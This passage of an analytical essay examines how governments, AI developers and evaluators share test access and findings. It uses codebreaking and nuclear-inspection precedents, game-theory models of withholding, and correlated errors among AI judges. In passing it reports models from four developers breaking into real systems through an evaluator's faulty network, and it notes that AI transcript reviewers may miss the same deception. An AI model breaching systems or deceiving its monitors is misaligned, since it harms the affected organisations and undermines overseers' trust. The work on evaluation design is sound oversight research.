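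The problem is worse between rival states. The two trials used chips from Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which are all American companies. China could reasonably fear that the US government had ordered one of them to build in a weakness, and it would not be reassured that every other customer's chips had the same weakness.

The two states could run each test twice, once on American chips and once on Chinese chips, and compare the results. This would help to catch false results, since one would go unnoticed only if both chips gave the same wrong answer. But it would make secrets less safe, because a weakness in either chip would leak the model and the questions. If a neutral intermediary ran the tests, the states would not depend on the chips, but both would have to trust its staff with all their secrets.

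## When allocation rules hold and when they break

Codebreakers, nuclear inspectors and AI testers have all had to settle who controls shared work and who sees the results. Their rules came under strain in different ways:

| Case | Who controlled the work | Who got the results | How the parties split the tasks | What happened under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army and Navy, 1940–42 | Each service, on its own days | Both services, which took turns supplying the White House | By odd and even dates, then by type of message | The Navy ran short of linguists and gave up diplomatic messages |
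| Britain and the US Army on Enigma, from 1943 | Mostly Britain, with an American party on site | Both, though Britain controlled delivery | By enemy | Cooperation grew closer |
| Central Bureau, Brisbane | MacArthur's headquarters | MacArthur's staff | Mixed teams | It quarrelled with Washington and barely cooperated with the Navy in Melbourne |
| British–American signals agreement, from 1946 | Each country, for its own agency | Both, with limited exceptions | By informal arrangement | Washington cut off Australia, but the exchange with Britain continued |
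| IAEA and Euratom, from 1992 | Both inspectorates | Both, each drawing its own conclusions | One inspector per task, with quality checks | Waste under the older rules led the two to write new ones |
| Test-ban monitoring network | Host states, under international supervision | All members | By location and type of sensor | Five Russian stations went silent in 2019, and Russia kept its place |
| UK AISI and CAISI, from 2024 | The institutes chose tests, but developers supplied the models | Developers and institutes, sometimes the public | Joint tests, with no public record of who ran what | The White House asked two developers to withhold new models from Britain |
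| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each company, when it tested the other's models | Both companies, then the public | Each wrote and ran its own tests | They limited the risk by testing public models |
| METR at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI, through the scope and the data | OpenAI in full, the public after redactions | METR answered seven agreed questions | METR got more data by reporting gaps |
| Irregular and its clients, 2026 | Irregular ran the network, and developers supplied the models | Each client, for its own models | By client | Models from four developers broke into real systems |
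| Gemini enclave trial, 2026 | Google DeepMind and the evaluators, each with a veto | The evaluators | Google supplied the model, the evaluators the questions | No known dispute |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not yet operating |

Holding the equipment or records usually mattered more than the wording of the agreement. Russia could switch off its own stations, OpenAI chose which transcripts METR saw first, and the US Army kept the diplomatic work once it had the Navy's records. In most of the cases, the parties also shared findings more easily than methods, though the test-ban data centre gives its members both.

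The arrangements differ most in whose secrets the work could expose. British and American codebreakers studied other countries' messages, so both allies gained when either succeeded. AI evaluators and nuclear inspectors look for faults in the parties themselves, and a developer may be better off if its evaluator finds nothing. The codebreakers' experience is therefore a good guide to how rivals might swap warnings about outside threats, but a poorer one to how a company will treat its own evaluator.

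### When sharing is worth the cost

Partners can cheat in several ways. Walsh notes in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* that a sender can lie, withhold what it knows or exaggerate how good its sources are. A recipient can pass material to outsiders, on purpose or because a spy has joined its staff. Withholding is the easiest to analyse, using a simple game theory model.

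Two parties send each other findings once per period, say once a year. Each gains b from what it receives and loses c from what it sends, counting staff time, the risk of a leak and any help the findings give a competitor. The weight δ (delta) is how much a party values the next period relative to the current one. At δ = 0.9, it values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain today. A party that secretly withholds its findings for one period saves c. Its partner notices with probability p and, if it does, ends the exchange for good.

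If the exchange ends, the party loses a net gain of b − c in every later period. With each period weighted by δ, those losses add up to δ(b − c)/(1 − δ). Sharing pays if p times that sum is at least as large as the saving c, which gives the condition:

**p ≥ c(1 − δ) / [δ(b − c)]**

Suppose b is 10 and c is 4. For a patient party with δ = 0.9, future exchange is worth 54, so a detection chance of about 0.07 is enough to stop it from withholding to save 4. For an impatient party with δ = 0.5, future exchange is worth only 6, and the chance has to be about 0.67. If δ is below 0.4, the party will withhold even if its partner is certain to notice.

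These numbers are illustrations, not estimates from a real exchange. The model also assumes that b and c stay the same, and that the partner never makes a false accusation and always carries out its threat.

A milder penalty deters less. If the partner resumes sharing after four periods, roughly as the United States did with Australia after 1948, deterring the patient party requires a detection chance of about 0.22 instead of 0.07.

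An exchange can also end for reasons unrelated to cheating. Engelsberg Ideas' *Five Eyes* recounts that Henry Kissinger demanded a suspension of the signals exchange with Britain in 1973 over disputes about the Middle East and Europe. In the 1980s the United States limited the intelligence it gave New Zealand after New Zealand refused port visits by nuclear-powered and nuclear-capable warships. If a patient party sees a one-in-three chance that politics will end the exchange before next year, its δ is effectively 0.6, and the required detection chance rises to about 0.44.

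Partners can make cheating less attractive by exchanging smaller amounts more often. A party that values next year at half of this year values next month at about 94% of this month. If it exchanges findings monthly, in amounts a twelfth as large, a detection chance of only about 4% a month is enough to deter it from cheating. That is a 38% chance over a year, compared with the 67% needed for a single annual exchange. The 1946 rule that each side send its material continuously and without request therefore helped discourage cheating as well as speed up the exchange.

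### Why racing rivals find it harder

A company racing to build the most capable AI may have a low δ. If it expects to pull far ahead, it will soon have little use for its rivals' findings. If it expects to fall behind for good, releasing its next model matters more to it than keeping its partners' goodwill.

It may also have a high c, because sharing what helps a rival can lose it customers. Suppose a finding costs a company 4 to share, and a rival uses it to take business worth 5 from the company. Sharing then costs the company 9 in total. If it gains 10 from what it receives in return, even a patient company with δ = 0.9 will share only if its rival is certain to notice withholding. At δ = 0.5, it will not share even then. Antitrust law raises the cost further if the material would reveal prices or launch dates.

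Rivals can still share things when they lose little by doing so. Suppose a company loses 1 by sending a warning about a new jailbreak and gains 10 from the warnings it receives in return. Even if the company is impatient, it will keep sharing as long as its chance of being caught withholding warnings is at least about 0.11. This may be why the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange such warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic gave away few commercial secrets when they tested each other's models in 2025, because those models were already public.

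### Where the condition fails

The signals agreement of 1946 fits the condition well. Both sides expected a long partnership, material arrived every day, and each had liaison staff at the other's centre. According to Engelsberg Ideas, Sir Edward Travis said during the 1945 negotiations that "any withholding would be obvious". Walsh argues instead that secrecy makes it unusually hard to tell whether a partner is sharing everything.

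Travis was probably right about routine traffic, because partners would notice if a listening post stopped sending. Walsh's argument applies better to a new technique, which a partner could keep to itself without interrupting that traffic. But sharing could last even if Walsh is right about most secrets, because partners who value future exchanges need only occasionally catch each other withholding information.

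The quarrel between the codebreakers in Brisbane and Melbourne also fits. Each side thought the other gave it little of value (a small b), and the Navy's commander also considered Brisbane a security risk (a large c).

The Russian stations do not fit this pattern. Everyone noticed the missing data in 2019, yet Russia stayed in the network. Expelling it would have meant losing data from the country whose tests the other members most wanted to monitor. Detection deters only if the partners are willing to punish, so p should be the chance that they both notice and act.

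Another weakness is that the condition has to hold for each party separately, as the British and American AI institutes show. Britain has much to lose if American developers stop supplying models. The US government can ask those developers to delay supplying them and still expect to benefit from Britain's research, so Britain would lose more than the US if it carried out a threat to end the exchange.

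### When to test twice

An evaluator with one spare team can send it to recheck an area another team has tested (A) or to test an area nobody has tested (B). Suppose a flaw is equally likely in both areas, and each team has a probability q of finding a flaw if there is one. Also suppose each test requires the same resources and the developer fixes every flaw a team finds.

The teams' errors may be correlated. The correlation, ρ (rho), is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. The chance that both teams miss a flaw is (1 − q)² + ρq(1 − q). Subtracting this from the first team's chance of missing it, 1 − q, leaves the extra chance of success that the second team provides:

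**q(1 − q)(1 − ρ)**

A team sent to B would find a flaw there with probability q. Sending the team to A instead is therefore better only if a flaw in A would do at least 1 / [(1 − q)(1 − ρ)] times as much harm as one in B.

Suppose areas A and B each contain 100 flaws, and each team has a probability q of 0.6 of finding any given flaw. The first team tests A and finds 60. If the two teams' errors are unrelated, a second team would find 24 of the remaining 40 flaws in A, or 60 if it tested B instead. The stakes in A must therefore be 2.5 times as high as in B to justify repeating the test. If the correlation between the teams' errors, ρ, is 0.5, the second team would find only 12 more flaws in A, and the stakes there must be five times as high.

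Nobody knows the right ρ for teams of AI evaluators, but studies of AI models that judge other models' answers offer a rough guide. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open-weight models. Among three stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

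With those correlations, the stakes in A would have to exceed those in B by these factors:

| Chance that a team finds a flaw | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.21 | ρ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7 | 22.7 |

Repeating a test is most useful when tests are poor, because the first team misses so much. This supports the view of Thurnherr and colleagues that several groups should replicate tests while the science is new. As tests improve, institutes should spread their teams more widely, except where a missed flaw could be catastrophic.

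Using tools from different companies does not ensure independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that, on the same set of questions, capable judges from different developers shared errors about as much as three of Google's Gemini models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

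Evaluators increasingly use AI to read transcripts, as METR did at OpenAI. If another evaluator reread them with a different company's best model, both models might miss the same deception. A weaker model could provide a more independent check. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between capable and open-weight judges, although the three most capable judges gave the most accurate majority verdict on the study's main set of questions.

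Human evaluators may overlap less in what they find. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators watch the same recordings of people using a piece of software. The evaluators identified 93 problems between them, but only 20% were found by all four, and 46% were found by just one. Still, the problems they missed were not fully independent. Each evaluator found about half of the problems, so if they had been independent, all four would have found fewer than 10% in common. Evidently, some problems were easy for everyone to see.

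Searches for security flaws overlap even less. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that other researchers had independently rediscovered 12.7% of the software vulnerabilities in their data. A large program has many flaws and a searcher has a small chance of finding any particular one, so a second search finds nearly as many new flaws as the first.

The formula counts only flaws found, but some parties repeat tests for other reasons. The IAEA rechecks Euratom's measurements partly to catch falsified ones. The British and American codebreakers also needed some overlap because either side could leave a task at short notice. The formula likewise understates the case for a second AI institute if one government might suppress its own institute's results.

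### Who decides what the agreement leaves out

No agreement covers everything, so somebody has to settle unforeseen questions. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call the power to do so the residual right of control and argue that it belongs to whoever owns the asset. In their example, a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies and later wants more. If the contract doesn't cover a further print run, the owner of the press decides whether to do it and can charge accordingly.

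By the same logic, a developer decides most of the questions that an evaluation contract leaves open, because it owns the model and the servers. If the developer gives an evaluator four days instead of five, the evaluator has little basis to object unless the contract sets a minimum period. UK AISI could settle more questions itself in its live-internet tests because it controlled the test environment, but it could also make bad decisions without anyone else having to approve them.

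Ownership also affects how much each party invests up front. Grossman and Hart argue that a party will invest less if someone else can later capture the gains. An evaluator might spend a year building tools for one company's systems, and the company might then refuse access or demand better terms. The evaluator has more reason to invest in a secret test set that it owns and can use on several companies' models.

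Giving the evaluator control of everything would have the opposite drawback, because developers would have less reason to build good research interfaces if an outsider could decide how to use them. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the party whose effort it improves most, after accounting for the effort it discourages in the other party. For a shared evaluator, this favours leaving control of the test questions with the evaluator and control of the model weights with the developer.

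The US Navy's loss of diplomatic codebreaking fits the theory. The Navy had no written right to resume the work, so it had to ask the service that now held the records. The OSS, which had no codebreakers of its own, was in an equally weak position.

The White House asked developers to withhold models from Britain, even though it did not own the models. Grossman and Hart allow for such intervention by counting as an owner's rights only those that a government has not taken away. Whatever the contract says, a developer therefore cannot promise an evaluator more than its government will let it provide.

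The model also assumes that both parties have the same information and can renegotiate later at no cost, so they always reach an efficient result eventually. These assumptions fit AI testing badly, because a developer knows far more about its AI model than an evaluator does, and there may be no time to renegotiate a few days before a release. An enclave avoids giving either side the final say, but if they cannot agree on how to handle an unforeseen problem, the test does not run.

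### One evaluator with several clients

Economists call a party that wants work done a principal and the party that does it an agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies what happens when several principals separately try to influence one agent. It shows that the principals' combined rewards always bring about the agent's action at the lowest total cost, but that the action itself is efficient only under certain conditions. For instance, if every client rewards an evaluator for speed, the evaluator may neglect a safety check that all of them would have wanted.

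The clients may also fail to supervise the evaluator even when they want the same thing. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard (2009) modelled two legislative committees that oversee one government agency. Either can pay for an audit, and both learn the result. If an audit costs 6 and is worth 5 to each committee, neither will pay for it alone, even though together they would gain 10. Better auditing methods can even leave the committees worse off, because each has more reason to wait for the other to act.

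Irregular's clients were in a similar position, because a thorough check of its network would have helped all four developers. But there is no evidence that any client skipped a check because it expected another to do it. Time pressure and misplaced trust in Irregular explain the failure just as well.

Clients could address this by sharing the cost of one inspection and sending everyone the report, but they may then inspect too much. *Monitoring a Common Agent*, a study of financial contracts, concludes that principals tend to monitor too much when they can coordinate their monitoring or verify one another's. In the old inspections of Euratom's plants, for example, two inspectorates took about twice as many samples as they needed. Clients of a shared evaluator should therefore agree on a maximum number of inspections as well as a minimum.

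Having several clients can also strengthen an agent, because it can cite one client's terms when negotiating with another, as METR could. The theory fits METR less well in another respect, because METR receives access instead of money as its reward, and a company can withdraw access without breaking any promise about fees.

### When one partner is in charge

Walsh argues that states can share intelligence despite distrusting each other if one of them takes charge. The dominant state interprets the agreement, watches its partner and punishes cheating. The weaker state accepts this in return for money, protection or intelligence. Walsh expects such a hierarchy when both sides gain a lot from sharing, cheating would do serious harm, and control would not take too many resources.

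His best example is the Gehlen Organization, a West German intelligence service led by a former German army officer, Reinhard Gehlen. The Americans valued its knowledge of Soviet forces but feared that Soviet spies had joined it or that former Nazis on its staff could be blackmailed. The CIA therefore placed its own people in every department, received all the reports, demanded the names of the staff and restricted where Gehlen could operate. West Germany got funding, listening posts and the beginnings of its own service, which became independent soon after the country joined NATO.

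In terms of the earlier condition, the CIA's presence raised p and its money raised b for the Germans. An embedded AI evaluator also raises p but lacks the CIA's other advantages. It is usually weaker than the developer it watches, and the developer can ask it to leave.

Walsh's argument is weaker for the agreement between the United States and Britain, where he also finds hierarchy, though less of it. He wrote while the agreement was still secret and believed that it gave each partner a region to cover. The released text assigns no regions, and in 1948 the partners refused fixed tasks, although some division by country did develop in practice, according to Engelsberg Ideas. Walsh also cites the limits on who could read shared material as evidence of hierarchy, but those limits bound both governments equally. His argument fits Australia better, because Australia had to accept rules it had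 no vote on and lost its access when the United States stopped trusting it.

Walsh later changed his emphasis. His book *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* treats Britain and the United States as partners who needed little formal structure, according to J. B. Webb's 2010 review of the same name. Webb adds that a rich state is not dominant if it badly needs something that few others can supply. This is somewhat reassuring for UK AISI, whose skills are scarce even though its government has less power than the US government. Webb also doubts that states would let their agencies specialise much for a partner's sake, and the 1948 refusal supports this doubt.

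The codebreakers in Brisbane and Melbourne show what can happen when nobody is in charge of both partners. General MacArthur received reports from both units, but he could not simply order them to share because Brisbane answered to his headquarters and Melbourne to the US Navy.

Walsh also says that the dominant partner must reassure the weaker one that it will not exploit its position. The White House does not seem to have done this when it asked to test new models before Britain could. If it promised to finish within a fixed number of days and leave UK AISI enough time to test before release, Britain would have more reason to accept testing second. The limited use protections proposed in Australia could reassure developers in the same way.

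### What secrecy and selection hide

The British–American agreement is easy to study because it lasted and both governments eventually published the text. Partners who gave up after a year or never signed anything left fewer records. Anyone who judges intelligence sharing by this agreement will probably overestimate how often it works. Walsh relied mainly on declassified American documents, so even his account of why West Germany and Britain agreed comes largely from the American side.

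With AI the bias may run the other way. The public learned about Irregular's faulty network because models attacked real organisations, but a warning that prevented a breach might never become news. Outsiders can't tell how often members of the Frontier Model Forum warn one another, or what they leave out.

Successful cheating leaves no public trace either. If partners notice only 7% of attempts to withhold something, they miss the other 93%. Decades without a scandal could mean that partners shared honestly, or that they cheated rarely and carefully.

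Repeated tests have a similar blind spot, because nobody can count the flaws that both teams missed. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and two teams each find 60, of which 48 are the same, so together they find 72. An analyst who assumes the teams' errors are unrelated would estimate the total at 75 (60 × 60 ÷ 48) and conclude that three flaws remain, when 28 do. The estimate is too low because the teams tend to miss the same flaws, and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors would produce this overlap.

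Measuring the correlation requires knowing the right answers in advance. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking AI judges against a small set of trusted examples. A shared evaluator could do the same by planting known flaws in a practice model and recording which ones each team misses.
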